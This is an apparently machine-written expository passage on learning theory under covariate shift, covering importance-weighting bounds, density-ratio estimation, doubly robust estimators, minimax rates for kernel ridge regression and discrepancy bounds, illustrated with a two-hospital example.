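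V² has the same role in the bounds of Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*. They assume that the analyst knows ρ exactly and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. For a fixed predictor, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target risk ≤ weighted training error + 2B ln(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2V² ln(1/δ) / n)

The proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which depends on the variance of the weighted loss as well as its largest possible value. B then appears only in a term of order 1/n, and V² appears in the term of order 1/√n. In the example with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, these terms are 0.001 and 0.041. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the largest possible value, would give 0.068. For a class of N predictors, ln(N/δ) replaces ln(1/δ), and with N = 1,000 the two terms sum to 0.077.

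Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose the class contains a predictor whose loss is 1 everywhere, and n is at least B²/(V² − 1). Then, with a probability above a small positive constant that does not depend on n, some predictor's weighted training error differs from its target risk by at least √((V² − 1)/(4n)). A better proof therefore could not remove V² from a guarantee that covers every predictor's weighted error. The lower bound does not apply to other estimates of the target risk. For example, dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n gives the exact target risk when the loss is constant.

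### When the weights misbehave

The largest ratio B is often infinite even when the two domains are nearly the same. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 0.05, for which ρ grows without limit in the tail. Very large weights occur only at inputs that are extremely unlikely in both domains, and V² is just 1.0025.

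Differences in spread are more dangerous. Suppose that the inputs are normal with the same mean in both domains, with variance s² in the source and t² in the target. If t² is larger than s², B is infinite. The second moment is

V² = s² / (t √(2s² − t²))

as long as t² is less than 2s². With s² = 0.9 and t² = 1, V² is 1.006 and weighting costs almost nothing. As the target variance approaches twice the source variance, V² goes to infinity. Many small shifts also add up, because the second moments of independent inputs multiply. If 100 inputs each have variances of 0.9 and 1, V² is 1.9, and with 1,000 inputs it is about 500.

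Cortes and colleagues tested values above and below this threshold in a classification experiment, in which each domain was a mixture of two normal distributions. When the source standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, above the critical value of 0.71, the error fell quickly with importance weighting. At 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points. In such cases the source produces only a few inputs far from the centre, and these get very large weights. If the source and target standard deviations are 1 and 10, the most extreme of n source inputs has a weight of order n^0.99, while the expected sum of all the weights is n, so the fit depends mostly on a few patients.

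If V² is finite but B is not, Cortes and colleagues have a weaker guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

target risk ≤ weighted training error + 2^(5/4) V [(k ln(2en/k) + ln(4/δ)) / n]^(3/8)

where k is the pseudo-dimension of the class of losses, a measure of its complexity. The proof divides each predictor's estimation error by the root mean square of its weighted loss, much like a z-score, so that a predictor with a more variable loss may have a larger error. The exponent 3/8 comes from a simplification, and they have a sharper but less readable version. The guarantee is weak at ordinary sample sizes. For k = 10, δ = 0.05 and V close to 1, the added term is 0.41 with 10,000 patients and 0.085 with a million.

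Several methods accept some bias in return for less variance. One raises the ratio to a power γ between 0 and 1, which moves from equal weights to full importance weighting as γ increases. Another uses the relative weight q/(αq + (1 − α)p), which cannot exceed 1/α. In the two-region example, a rare-region patient has nine times the weight of a common-region patient. Setting γ = ½ reduces this to three times, and relative weights with α = ½ reduce it to 2.3 times. With γ = ½ the effective sample size rises from 3,600 to 8,000, but the rare region then makes up only 25% of the weighted sample instead of 50%, so the model is fitted to a different mix of patients from the target's.

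Kimura and Hino (2023), in *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation*, show that both methods belong to a two-parameter family, and they search this family for the best weights. Their experiments used known input densities, which an analyst would rarely have.

Analysts also cap the largest weights, with mixed results. In Cortes and colleagues' experiment, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it worsened the predictions. Replacing each weight with the average weight in its quantile group, using cross-validation to choose the number of groups, sped up learning. Cortes and colleagues expect capping to help less when the large weights are correct than when they come from estimation error. For kernel ridge regression, however, Ma and colleagues prove that suitably capped weights achieve the best possible rate when V² is finite.

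### Estimating the density ratio

The ratio depends only on the inputs, so the analyst can estimate it without target outcomes. Sugiyama and colleagues fit the ratio directly, choosing ρ̂ so that the reweighted source distribution is close to the target distribution. They warn that estimating p and q separately and then dividing tends to perform poorly, because densities are hard to estimate when there are many inputs.

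A least-squares method shows how direct estimation is possible. The analyst would like to choose a function g that minimises its mean squared distance from ρ, but ρ is unknown. Expanding the square and applying the change of measure to the middle term gives

E_P[(g − ρ)²] = E_P[g²] − 2E_Q[g] + V²

The analyst can estimate the first term from the source inputs and the second from the target inputs. V² does not depend on g, so the analyst can minimise the rest without knowing V². If g is constant within each region of the two-region example, the solution in each region is that region's share of target patients divided by its share of source patients. Because V² is unknown, though, the analyst can tell which of several estimates is closest to ρ but not how close it is. Estimating V² from the data is risky because any finite sample gives a finite estimate even when V² is infinite.

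Kernel mean matching estimates the weights directly, without first estimating the density ratio as a function. Awad and Atia (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Domain Adaptation*, describe it as choosing weights between 0 and B, with an average of 1, that bring the average kernel features of the weighted source as close as possible to those of the target. In finite samples, even the true weights leave a distance of order √(B²/n + 1/n_Q) between the two averages, where n and n_Q are the numbers of source and target inputs. A large B therefore makes matching harder, and a larger target sample reduces only the second term.

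How much harm does an error in the ratio do? Write Err_ρ for the root mean squared error √E_P[(ρ̂ − ρ)²]. If the loss ℓ never exceeds 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

target risk ≤ E_P[ρ̂ ℓ] + Err_ρ

Zhang, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *A One-step Approach to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove a squared version of this inequality. They point out that the usual procedure minimises the ratio error first and then the weighted loss, although the bound depends on both. Their method minimises the two together. Squared loss has no upper limit, so for regression they state the guarantee for Tukey's bisquare loss, which levels off at 1 for large residuals. Yu et al. (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of the Effect of Density Ratio Estimation in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, analyse how two ratio estimators affect a classifier's final error.

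The ratio term can greatly overstate how much a wrong ratio changes the weighted error. Suppose the analyst in the two-region example thinks 45% of target patients are in the rare region, when the true figure is 50%. Err_ρ is then 0.17, and the bound grows by that amount, but the weighted error only falls from 0.025 to 0.0235. The gap is large because the bound has to allow for a loss of 1 wherever the ratio is wrong, whereas the model's squared error is at most 0.04.

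### The doubly robust estimator

The ratio term is a problem for flexible estimators, whose errors often shrink more slowly than 1/√n. The doubly robust estimator, which Lee and Ma take from earlier work by Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi, reduces the problem by combining ρ̂ with a preliminary estimate f̂_0 of the mean function, in the objective given earlier. With unlimited data, expanding the squares shows that this objective equals the target error of f, plus terms that do not involve f, plus

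2 E_P[(ρ̂ − ρ)(f̂_0 − f_0) f]

This remainder is the only source of bias, and it vanishes if either preliminary estimate is exact. Let Err_f be the root mean squared error of f̂_0 over the source. If predictions lie between −1 and 1, two predictors differ by at most 2, so the remainder can distort a comparison between them by at most 4 Err_ρ Err_f.

Lee and Ma turn this into a finite-sample bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to constants,

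target error ≤ Err_ρ Err_f + √(ln(1/δ)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n_Q) + Rad_n + Rad_{n_Q}

where the Rademacher complexities are those of the differences f − f_0, over source inputs for Rad_n and target inputs for Rad_{n_Q}. Since the errors multiply, both can shrink slowly. If each is of order n^(−1/4), the product is of order n^(−1/2), the same as the sampling terms. At n = 10,000, that means two errors of about 0.1 and a product of 0.01, while the simpler bound for weighting would add the full 0.1. A ratio error of order n^(−1/3) would allow an even slower n^(−1/6) for f̂_0. One accurate estimate is enough for the product to vanish, provided the other error stays bounded.

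The theorem assumes that the mean functions are equal, that the class contains f_0, and that outcomes and predictions lie between −1 and 1. Both preliminary estimates, ρ̂ and f̂_0, must also be bounded. The proof treats them as fixed, so Lee and Ma suggest estimating them on one half of the data and fitting the final predictor on the other. The true ratio ρ may be unbounded, but if it is and ρ̂ has a fixed upper limit, Err_ρ cannot go to zero, and f̂_0 has to be accurate on its own.

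The constants are large. In the two-region example, an accurate ρ̂ reaches 5. If |f̂_0| is at most 1 and δ = 0.05, the main sampling terms of the full theorem add up to about 4.1 with 10,000 patients in each domain. The squared distance between two functions with values between −1 and 1 cannot exceed 4, so the bound is vacuous at that sample size. Reducing these terms to 0.1 would take about 17 million patients in each domain.

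Unweighted least squares is a simpler alternative when the class contains f_0, because it already estimates the right function. If the complexity of the class shrinks like 1/√n, the ordinary generalisation bound shows that the source error of the unweighted fit shrinks at least that fast, and the B bound gives the same rate on the target. So when B is finite, the doubly robust bound has no better rate than the bound for unweighted least squares, which needs neither ρ̂ nor f̂_0. The doubly robust bound can have an advantage when B is infinite and V² is finite. The V bound then guarantees only a rate of n^(−1/4) for the unweighted fit, and a capped estimate of the ratio can improve on this if the analyst raises the cap slowly as n grows.

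The case for the estimator is stronger when the class is misspecified, because unweighted least squares can then converge to the wrong predictor, as in the straight-line example. Lee and Ma assume that the class is not misspecified, but the bias calculation does not depend on that assumption. The remainder still compares any two bounded predictors, including the fitted one and the best one in the class for the target, and its effect is at most 4 Err_ρ Err_f.

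## How fast target error can fall under covariate shift

Weighted and unweighted training both come with guarantees under covariate shift, but a guarantee for one method leaves open whether another method could do much better. The minimax rate settles this for a whole class of problems, such as all mean functions of a given smoothness combined with all pairs P and Q whose density ratio is at most B. It is the order of magnitude of

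smallest, over all methods, of the largest expected target error over all problems in the class

An upper bound on this quantity comes from analysing one method and showing that its error is small on every problem in the class. A lower bound comes from showing that every possible method has at least a certain error on some problem in the class. If the two bounds agree up to constant or logarithmic factors, no method can improve on the analysed method's worst-case error by more than those factors. The analysed method may still be a poor choice for a particular pair of hospitals, because the rate depends only on the hardest problem in the class.

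For parametric models, target error usually falls at the rate 1/n. The function classes below have no fixed number of parameters, so their rates are slower. Flexible models also need source patients near the target patients, because they cannot extrapolate as a correct linear model can.

### Kernel ridge regression with a bounded density ratio

The functions generated by a kernel can be written as f = Σ θ_j φ_j, where the φ_j are fixed functions that are orthonormal under the target distribution Q, meaning that E_Q[φ_j φ_k] is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Each φ_j has an eigenvalue μ_j, and the squared norm of f is Σ θ_j²/μ_j, so a coefficient of a given size adds more to the norm when its eigenvalue is small. We assume that μ_j falls like j^(−2α) for some α > ½, where a larger α means a smoother class. For functions of d inputs with s derivatives, α is typically s/d. For example, α = 1 for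 functions of one input with one derivative.

Ma and colleagues assume that f_0 has norm 1, that the noise has variance of order σ² and light tails, and that ρ never exceeds B. They prove that unweighted kernel ridge regression with a suitable penalty then satisfies, with high probability,

target error ≤ c (σ² B log n / n)^(2α/(2α+1))

for some constant c. They also construct a pair P and Q for which no method can guarantee an expected error below a constant times (σ²B/n)^(2α/(2α+1)). The two bounds differ only by the logarithm.

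Since B and n appear only through B/n, in the worst case n source patients are about as informative as n/B target patients. The error grows by less than a factor of B. With α = 1 and B = 8, it is multiplied by 8^(2/3) = 4, whereas multiplying an ordinary source bound by B would give a factor of 8. The factor rises to 5.9 with α = 3 and approaches 8 as the class becomes smoother.

The lower bound uses a pair of input distributions. A target input is a long list of entries, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. A source input comes from the same distribution with probability 1/B and is otherwise all zeros. The functions in the class are linear in the entries, so they all equal zero at the zero input. A patient with that input therefore provides no information about f_0, which leaves only about n/B useful source patients.

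Most real pairs waste less data than this. In the two-region example B is 5, which gives a worst-case factor of 5^(2/3) = 2.9. Suppose that the inputs within each region have the same distribution at both hospitals, and that the error in a region is proportional to the number of its patients raised to the power −2/3. Compared with a target sample of the same size, the source sample has 1.8 times as many patients in the common region and 0.2 times as many in the rare one. The target error is then multiplied by

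0.5 × 1.8^(−2/3) + 0.5 × 0.2^(−2/3) = 1.8

so n source patients are worth about n/2.4 target patients rather than n/5.

### How the proof uses the bound on the ratio

Because the φ_j are orthonormal under Q, the target error of an estimate is the sum of the squared errors in its coefficients, Σ (θ̂_j − θ_j)². Write φ(x) for the list of all φ_j(x), and let Σ_P = E_P[φφᵀ]. The change of measure gives

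I = E_Q[φφᵀ] = E_P[ρφφᵀ] ⪯ B E_P[φφᵀ] = BΣ_P

where A ⪯ C means that vᵀAv ≤ vᵀCv for every vector v. Hence Σ_P ⪰ I/B. The curvature of the source risk in the coefficients is 2Σ_P, so it is at least 2/B in every direction, and a mistake that matters in the target must also show up, at least faintly, in the source.

Let Σ̂_P be the sample version of Σ_P, M the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and w_i the noise in the outcome of patient i. The error of the ridge estimate is then

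θ̂ − θ = −λ(Σ̂_P + λM⁻¹)⁻¹ M⁻¹θ + (Σ̂_P + λM⁻¹)⁻¹ (1/n) Σ w_i φ(x_i)

The first term is the bias that the penalty introduces, and the second is the effect of noise. If λ is not too small, a concentration inequality shows that Σ̂_P + λM⁻¹ is, with high probability, at least half of Σ_P + λM⁻¹. Ma and colleagues then replace Σ_P by its lower limit I/B and obtain

target error ≤ 4λB‖f_0‖² + 80σ²B (log n / n) Σ μ_j/(μ_j + λB)

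Each term of the last sum is close to 1 when μ_j is well above λB and close to 0 when μ_j is well below it, so the sum roughly counts the eigenvalues above λB. For μ_j = j^(−2α), this count is about (λB)^(−1/(2α)). A larger λ raises the bias and lowers the count. Setting the two parts equal gives λB = (σ²B log n / n)^(2α/(2α+1)), which is the rate stated above.

### Why the penalty must shrink as B grows

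Dividing that solution by B gives the penalty itself:

λ = B^(−1/(2α+1)) (σ² log n / n)^(2α/(2α+1))

With α = 1, a ratio bound of 8 halves the best penalty. In a direction where the source inputs vary only 1/B as much as the target inputs, the data have 1/B as much influence on the fit, but the penalty is unchanged. A penalty of λ therefore shrinks the coefficient as much as a penalty of λB would with target data. An analyst who tunes λ to minimise source error will tend to over-smooth where target patients are common and source patients are rare. Setting λ by the formula requires a value for B, but not the value of ρ at each input.

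If the analyst knows that ‖f_0‖ = 1, least squares over all functions with norm at most 1 is minimax optimal when there is no shift, but Ma and colleagues prove that it can lose this optimality under covariate shift. For α = 1, σ² = 1 and any B between order (log n)² and order n^(2/3), they construct a problem on which the expected target error of constrained least squares is at least a constant times B³/n². At B = n^(2/3) this lower bound is a constant, so the error does not go to zero as n grows. Ridge regression has an error of order (B/n)^(2/3) = n^(−2/9) on the same problems, up to logarithms.

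In their construction, the true function is f_0(x) = x_1, which has the largest norm allowed. The input x_1 is +1 or −1 in the target but is nonzero for only about one in B source patients. Lowering its coefficient from 1 to t therefore raises the target risk by (1 − t)² but the source risk by only (1 − t)²/B. It also frees 1 − t² of the squared norm, which least squares uses to fit noise with the other inputs.

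Ridge regression does not set a fixed limit on the norm of its estimate, so with a small λ the estimate can have a larger norm than f_0. Ma and colleagues simulated ridge regression on these problems with 8,000 to 128,000 observations, and the squared norm of the estimate rose steadily with B.

Constrained least squares is proved to do worse than ridge regression only under severe shifts. Its lower bound, B³/n², exceeds the ridge rate, (B/n)^(2/3), only when B is larger than n^(4/7). With n = 10,000 and constants ignored, the proof covers ratio bounds B between about 190 and 460. For smaller B, the lower bound does not rule out constrained least squares doing as well as ridge regression.

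### Capped weights when the ratio is unbounded

If B is infinite, the inequality Σ_P ⪰ I/B says nothing. Weighting restores the link between the domains, because E_P[ρφφᵀ] equals I exactly, but very large weights make the estimate unstable. Ma and colleagues therefore give each patient the weight ρ(x_i) or √(nV²), whichever is smaller, and add the usual penalty. If V² is finite, then with high probability

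target error ≤ c (σ² V² log³ n / n)^(2α/(2α+1))

For this larger class, the error bound has V² in place of B and more logarithmic factors. No method can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. V² never exceeds the largest ratio, so the class includes every source-target pair whose ratio is at most V². The earlier lower bound therefore applies with V² in place of B.

The cap, √(nV²), is far looser than the capping that Cortes and colleagues found harmful. The average of ρ over the target is V², so by Markov's inequality ρ exceeds the cap with probability at most V/√n under the target distribution. In the two-region example with 10,000 patients, the cap is 167 and the largest ratio is 5, so the cap changes no weights.

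The theorem assumes that the analyst knows ρ and that no φ_j exceeds 1 in absolute value. Under these assumptions, Ma and colleagues obtain an error of order V²D/n for a class with D coefficients, which falls much faster than the √(V²D/n) from the earlier bounds of Cortes and colleagues for weighted training. With D = 10, V² = 2.78, n = 10,000 and σ² = 1, these are 0.003 and 0.05 before constants and logarithms. The slower rate applies more widely because it does not require the class to contain f_0.

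Later work extends these results to other losses and algorithms. Feng and colleagues prove matching rates for losses that satisfy their local curvature condition, and find that the unweighted fit is suboptimal when only V² is finite. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (Fan, Guo and Shi, 2025) treats ridge regression as one of a family of methods that differ in how they handle directions with small eigenvalues. Ridge regression shrinks these directions gradually, spectral cut-off drops those with eigenvalues below λ, and gradient descent stopped after t steps behaves much like ridge regression with a penalty of 1/t.

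When the mean function lies in the kernel's space and α = 1, the weighted versions of these methods have a squared error of order n^(−2/3) if the ratio is bounded. If the ratio is unbounded but all its moments are suitably limited, the guarantee weakens to n^(−1/2). Fan and colleagues show that clipping the weights can bring the rate arbitrarily close to n^(−2/3).

Computation is another obstacle, because the kernel matrix for 10,000 patients has 100 million entries. Nyström subsampling reduces the computation by restricting the solution to combinations of similarities to a small random subset of the inputs. In *Convergence Analysis of Nyström Subsampling in Covariate Shift Adaptation for Misspecified Case*, Myleiko, Solodky and Semenov (2026) bound the excess target risk of this method when f_0 lies outside the kernel's space and the density ratio is bounded. They also work out how much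 extra data the analyst needs to keep the same rate when the ratio must be estimated.

### Measuring overlap in neighbourhoods

B and V² compare the two densities point by point. A method that predicts by averaging over nearby patients depends more directly on how many source patients there are in the neighbourhood of a target patient. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure this with the transfer exponent, which they introduced for classification. It is the smallest κ for which, at every target input x and for every radius r up to some limit,

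P(ball of radius r around x) ≥ c r^κ Q(ball of radius r around x)

for some constant c > 0. A bounded density ratio gives κ = 0, with c = 1/B. The exponent can be finite even when there is no density ratio. If the source inputs fill a square evenly and the target inputs all lie on a line through it, small balls around points on the line have source probability of order r² and target probability of order r, so κ = 1.

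Pathak, Ma and Wainwright proposed a finer measure for regression in 2022. Instead of the worst target input, it uses an average over the target:

S(h) = E_Q[1 / P(ball of radius h around X)]

One estimator predicts the outcome at x by averaging the outcomes of the source patients within distance h of x. If f_0 is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the distance between inputs, the squared bias is of order h². The variance at x is about σ² divided by the number of patients averaged, so its average over the target is of order S(h)/n. The target error is then at most a constant times (h² + S(h)/n), and the analyst would like to choose the h that minimises this bound. *Covariate shift in nonparametric regression with Markovian design* (Trottner, 2023) uses the same kind of measure for source data collected in sequence, where each input may depend on the one before.

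Suppose there is one input, between 0 and 1. The target is uniform and the source has density 3x², so source patients are scarce near zero. Both B and V² are infinite. A source interval of length r at zero has probability r³, so κ = 2. S(h) is of order h⁻², and minimising h² + 1/(nh²) gives an error of order n^(−1/2). An analyst who knew only that κ = 2 would have to allow for S(h) of order h⁻³, which gives the slower rate n^(−2/5).

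The best possible rate is faster than either. *Synergistic Learning in Domain Adaptation with a Known Link* (2026) derives it for source densities of this kind, and for 3x² it is n^(−3/5). A good method uses wide neighbourhoods near zero and narrow ones elsewhere. The interval from 0 to h contains about nh³ source patients, so the squared bias, of order h², balances the variance, of order 1/(nh³), when h = n^(−1/5). The squared error in the interval is then of order h², but only a share h of the target lies there, so the interval contributes on the order of h³ = n^(−3/5) to the target error.

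| Basis of the guarantee | Rate | Value at n = 10,000, constants ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer exponent κ = 2 | n^(−2/5) | 0.025 |
| Average S(h), one bandwidth | n^(−1/2) | 0.010 |
| Best method for this pair | n^(−3/5) | 0.0040 |
| No shift | n^(−2/3) | 0.0022 |

The first two guarantees are pessimistic here because they must also hold for much more irregular pairs with the same κ or S(h), and because no single bandwidth suits both ends of the interval.

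The same theory gives a rough estimate of how much target outcomes would help once the second hospital starts to collect them. With n = 10,000 source patients and the density 3x², fewer than about n^(3/5) = 250 labelled target patients would not improve the rate. With 1,000 labelled target patients, the best error from using both samples is of order 0.0032, compared with 0.0040 from the source alone and 0.010 from the target alone.

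### The transfer function

Neither neighbourhood measure works when the inputs are unbounded. The average of 1/P(ball) is then infinite even if P and Q are identical. Ma and colleagues point out that the transfer exponent can also be infinite for two normal distributions with the same mean and different variances, even though V² is finite.

Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, replaces both measures with the transfer function,

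T(γ) = E_Q[p(X)^(−γ)]

It is large if many target patients have inputs where the source density p is low. As γ increases from zero, T(γ) typically becomes infinite at some point, and the location of that point, γ*, determines the rate. Suppose that f_0 is bounded and that |f_0(x) − f_0(x′)| is at most a constant times the distance raised to a power s between 0 and 1. With d inputs, the usual exponent without shift is r = 2s/(2s + d). Zamolodtchikov proves that, up to logarithms and for every γ below γ*,

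target error ≤ c T(min(γ, r)) n^(−min(γ, r))

The method that gives this bound averages the outcomes of the nearest source patients, using more of them where the source is dense. If the number of neighbours is chosen well, the squared error at x is of order (n p(x))^(−r). Because f_0 is bounded, the error is also at most a constant, so it is at most of order (n p(x))^(−γ) for any γ ≤ r. Averaging over the target gives a bound of order n^(−γ) T(γ). The method estimates p from the source inputs and can be used without knowing Q or γ*.

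Pareto distributions, which have heavy tails, make the calculation easy. Suppose that the share of source patients with an input above x is (1 + x)^(−a), and that the share of target patients is (1 + x)^(−b). The source density is a(1 + x)^(−a−1), so

T(γ) = a^(−γ) b ∫ (1 + x)^(γ(a+1) − b − 1) dx

with the integral running from zero to infinity. It is finite exactly when γ(a + 1) < b, which gives γ* = b/(a + 1).

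If a = 3 and b = 1, an input above 9 occurs in 0.1% of source patients and 10% of target patients, and both B and V² are infinite. Here γ* is 1/4. For a Lipschitz function of one input, r is 2/3, so the rate is about n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−2/3) without shift on a bounded range. Halving the error takes 16 times as many source patients.

The shift accounts for only part of this. The target's own tail is so heavy that even labelled target data would give only n^(−1/2), because the corresponding index for Q with itself is b/(b + 1) = 1/2. The two rates imply that n source patients reduce error about as much as √n labelled target patients, so 10,000 source patients are equivalent to about 100. In the bounded-ratio case the loss was a fixed factor B, but here the factor grows with the sample size. If the two hospitals swap roles, γ* is 3/2 and the rate returns to n^(−2/3), because the source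 then has a heavier tail than the target.

Zamolodtchikov's lower bounds match these rates up to logarithmic factors and come from Pareto pairs, so the slow rates do not depend on contrived distributions. The theory requires the probability of a ball of radius up to 1 to be roughly the density at its centre times its volume. Pareto and exponential distributions satisfy this condition, but normal distributions and densities that fall to zero like 3x² do not. For the 3x² source, γ* is 1/2, which would give a rate of n^(−1/2), but the best rate is n^(−3/5). Zamolodtchikov concludes that the rate outside this class must depend on some further property of the distributions.

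### What unlabelled target inputs add

The lower bound of Ma and colleagues holds for a fixed pair P and Q, so it applies even to methods that use exact knowledge of both distributions. Even unlimited unlabelled target inputs therefore cannot improve the worst-case rate for a bounded ratio. They can still help the analyst reach that rate, because the best penalty depends on the shift and the bound B on the ratio is rarely known.

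Wang (2023), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift*, shows the problem in a simulation with f_0(x) = cos(2πx) − 1 on the interval from 0 to 1. Five-sixths of the source inputs fall in the lower half of the interval, and five-sixths of the target inputs in the upper half, so B = 5. With 250 labelled source observations and a noise variance of 1, ridge regression had these errors:

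| Penalty λ | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| 0.0032 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| 0.0128 | 0.046 | 0.100 |

An analyst who chose the penalty by source error would pick 0.0032, and the target error would be about 40% higher than with 0.0008.

Wang's remedy estimates the missing target outcomes. The analyst splits the labelled source data in two and fits candidate models with many different penalties to the first part. The analyst then fits an imputation model with a very small penalty to the second part and uses its predictions at the target inputs as pseudo-labels. The analyst chooses the candidate whose predictions are closest to the pseudo-labels on average. Unlike weighted cross-validation, this method does not require a density ratio.

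It may seem odd to judge models against another model's predictions, especially since the small penalty makes the imputation model too wiggly to be a good predictor itself. Let f̃ be the imputation model and f a candidate. Then

(f − f̃)² = (f − f_0)² − 2(f − f_0)(f̃ − f_0) + (f̃ − f_0)²

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking. The middle term can distort the ranking, but if f̃ − f_0 is mostly noise, its sign varies across inputs and much of it averages out over the target, whereas a systematic bias in f̃ would not. Wang proves that the imputation model's variance matters much less than its bias, which is why a small penalty works.

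In the simulation, Wang used 500 unlabelled target inputs and a second set of 250 labelled source observations. Validation with pseudo-labels gave a better fit in the upper half of the interval than validation with source outcomes, and a fit comparable to validation with noiseless target outcomes. The general theorem expresses accuracy in terms of an effective sample size, which is the number of labelled target observations that would be as informative as the source sample. The method attains the minimax rate for this effective size, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing the shift in advance. It can do so even if the target distribution has no density with respect to the source distribution, provided that f_0 lies in the kernel's space.

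Methods that use weights need target inputs for a different reason, to estimate ρ. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* considers a neural network trained on several sources and bounds its target error by a regression term plus a term for the errors in the estimated ratios. The regression term falls at the minimax rate in an effective sample size, up to logarithmic factors. More unlabelled inputs reduce the second term, but they stop improving the rate once that term is smaller than the first.

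### Estimating the target error itself

An analyst with a fixed predictor may only want to know its target risk, which is a single average and can be easier to estimate than the whole mean function. Nearest-neighbour matching finds the source example most similar to each target input and uses the predictor's loss on that example to estimate its unknown loss on the target input. Each estimate is very noisy, but the noise averages out over the target sample.

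Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, proves that if the expected loss is bounded and Lipschitz in the input, the mean squared error of this estimate is at most a constant times

1/n_Q + 1/n + n^(−min(1, 2/d))

where n_Q is the number of target inputs. The result also needs a finite V² and a finite T(½), along with mild conditions on the densities, so it does not cover the Pareto example. With one or two inputs, the estimate is as accurate, up to a constant, as an ordinary average. With ten inputs, the last term is n^(−1/5), which is 0.16 at n = 10,000, and matched patients are usually too dissimilar for the estimate to be useful. Viel also analyses a version that fits a local polynomial to several neighbours, which reduces this bias if the expected loss is smooth enough.

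A hospital cannot work out its error from a rate alone, because the constants are unknown or very large. Hou and Xia (2026) come closer to a usable figure in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift*. They fit kernel ridge regression with capped weights, then repeat the fit many times with random multipliers on the observations (the multiplier bootstrap). The spread of the repeated fits gives a radius around the estimate, measured as a root mean squared distance over the target. If f_0 lies within this radius with 95% probability, the squared radius is an upper bound on the target error at that confidence level. Hou and Xia prove that the coverage is approximately correct under conditions on the kernel and the density ratio. Their theorems assume the ratio is known, so the radius does not include the error from estimating it.

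## Discrepancy bounds: source error plus a distance between domains

The guarantees for reweighting and kernel ridge regression assume covariate shift and enough overlap between the domains. Discrepancy bounds need neither assumption. They add to the source error a distance between P and Q that the analyst can estimate from unlabelled inputs. A further term, which depends on target outcomes, accounts for changes in the mean function and the limitations of the hypothesis class.

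### A distance that depends on the hypothesis class

The crude three-term bound measured the shift in inputs by total variation, which compares the probabilities of every possible set of inputs. Most of these sets are irrelevant to a given hypothesis class. In binary classification, a classifier's error is the probability of the set where it disagrees with the true labels. Because the true labels are unknown, Ben-David and colleagues, in papers from 2007 and 2010, used the sets where two classifiers in the class disagree. Their distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any such set under P and Q. For example, if every classifier labels the inputs above some threshold as positive, two classifiers disagree on an interval, so the distance compares only the probabilities of intervals.

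Mansour and colleagues extended the idea to other losses, including those used in regression. For a loss ℓ and a hypothesis class H, the discrepancy is

disc(P, Q) = max over g, g′ in H of |E_P[ℓ(g, g′)] − E_Q[ℓ(g, g′)]|

For squared loss, this is the most that the mean squared distance between two predictors can change from source to target. Under covariate shift, if H contains both f and f_0, setting g = f and g′ = f_0 gives

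target error ≤ source error + disc(P, Q)

In the two-region example, if the squared distance between two predictors is a in the common region and b in the rare one, its mean is 0.9a + 0.1b in the source and 0.5a + 0.5b in the target. The difference is 0.4(a − b). If a predictor has one value in each region, chosen freely between 0 and 1, then a − b can reach 1 and the discrepancy is 0.4, the same as the total variation. If the class contains only constant predictors, a always equals b and the discrepancy is 0. If each predictor's two values can differ by at most 0.1, the discrepancy is 0.144.

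In this example, the first class gives a bound of 0.413 for the fixed model, no better than the total-variation bound, because the maximum includes pairs of predictors that differ by 1 in one region and agree in the other. If the analyst could narrow the class to predictors within 0.2 of one another, the bound would fall to 0.029, but the narrower class would still have to contain f_0.

### Two general bounds

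When the mean functions differ, or lie outside the class, the bounds need more terms. Write ℓ_P(a, b) for E_P[ℓ(a, b)], and ℓ_Q(a, b) for the same average over the target. Assume that the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, as absolute loss does. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues, in the form that Mansour and colleagues give, is

ℓ_Q(f, f_t) ≤ ℓ_P(f, f_s) + disc(P, Q) + min over g in H of [ℓ_P(g, f_s) + ℓ_Q(g, f_t)]

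The last term is the joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error that a single predictor in the class can reach. It is small only if some predictor in the class does well in both domains.

Mansour and colleagues replace the joint error with terms for the best predictor in each domain. Let h_s be the predictor in H with the smallest source error and h_t the one with the smallest target error. Their bound is

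ℓ_Q(f, f_t) ≤ ℓ_Q(h_t, f_t) + ℓ_P(f, h_s) + ℓ_P(h_s, h_t) + disc(P, Q)

The proof has three steps. The triangle inequality in the target gives

ℓ_Q(f, f_t) ≤ ℓ_Q(f, h_t) + ℓ_Q(h_t, f_t)

Both f and h_t are in the class, so moving the first term to the source costs at most the discrepancy:

ℓ_Q(f, h_t) ≤ ℓ_P(f, h_t) + disc(P, Q)

Finally, the triangle inequality in the source gives

ℓ_P(f, h_t) ≤ ℓ_P(f, h_s) + ℓ_P(h_s, h_t)

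Adding these up gives the bound. The published proof goes through h_s first and ends with ℓ_Q(h_s, h_t) instead of ℓ_P(h_s, h_t), but both versions are correct.

An analyst can estimate how far f is from h_s, but not how far h_s is from h_t or how well h_t predicts in the target domain. Like the joint error, those last two quantities depend on target outcomes.

### Misspecification under pure covariate shift

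The unobservable terms can be large even when the mean function is the same in both domains. Suppose that f_0 is 0 in the common region and 1 in the rare one at both hospitals, and that the class contains only constants. Only a tenth of source patients are in the rare region, so under squared loss the best source constant is 0.1. Then

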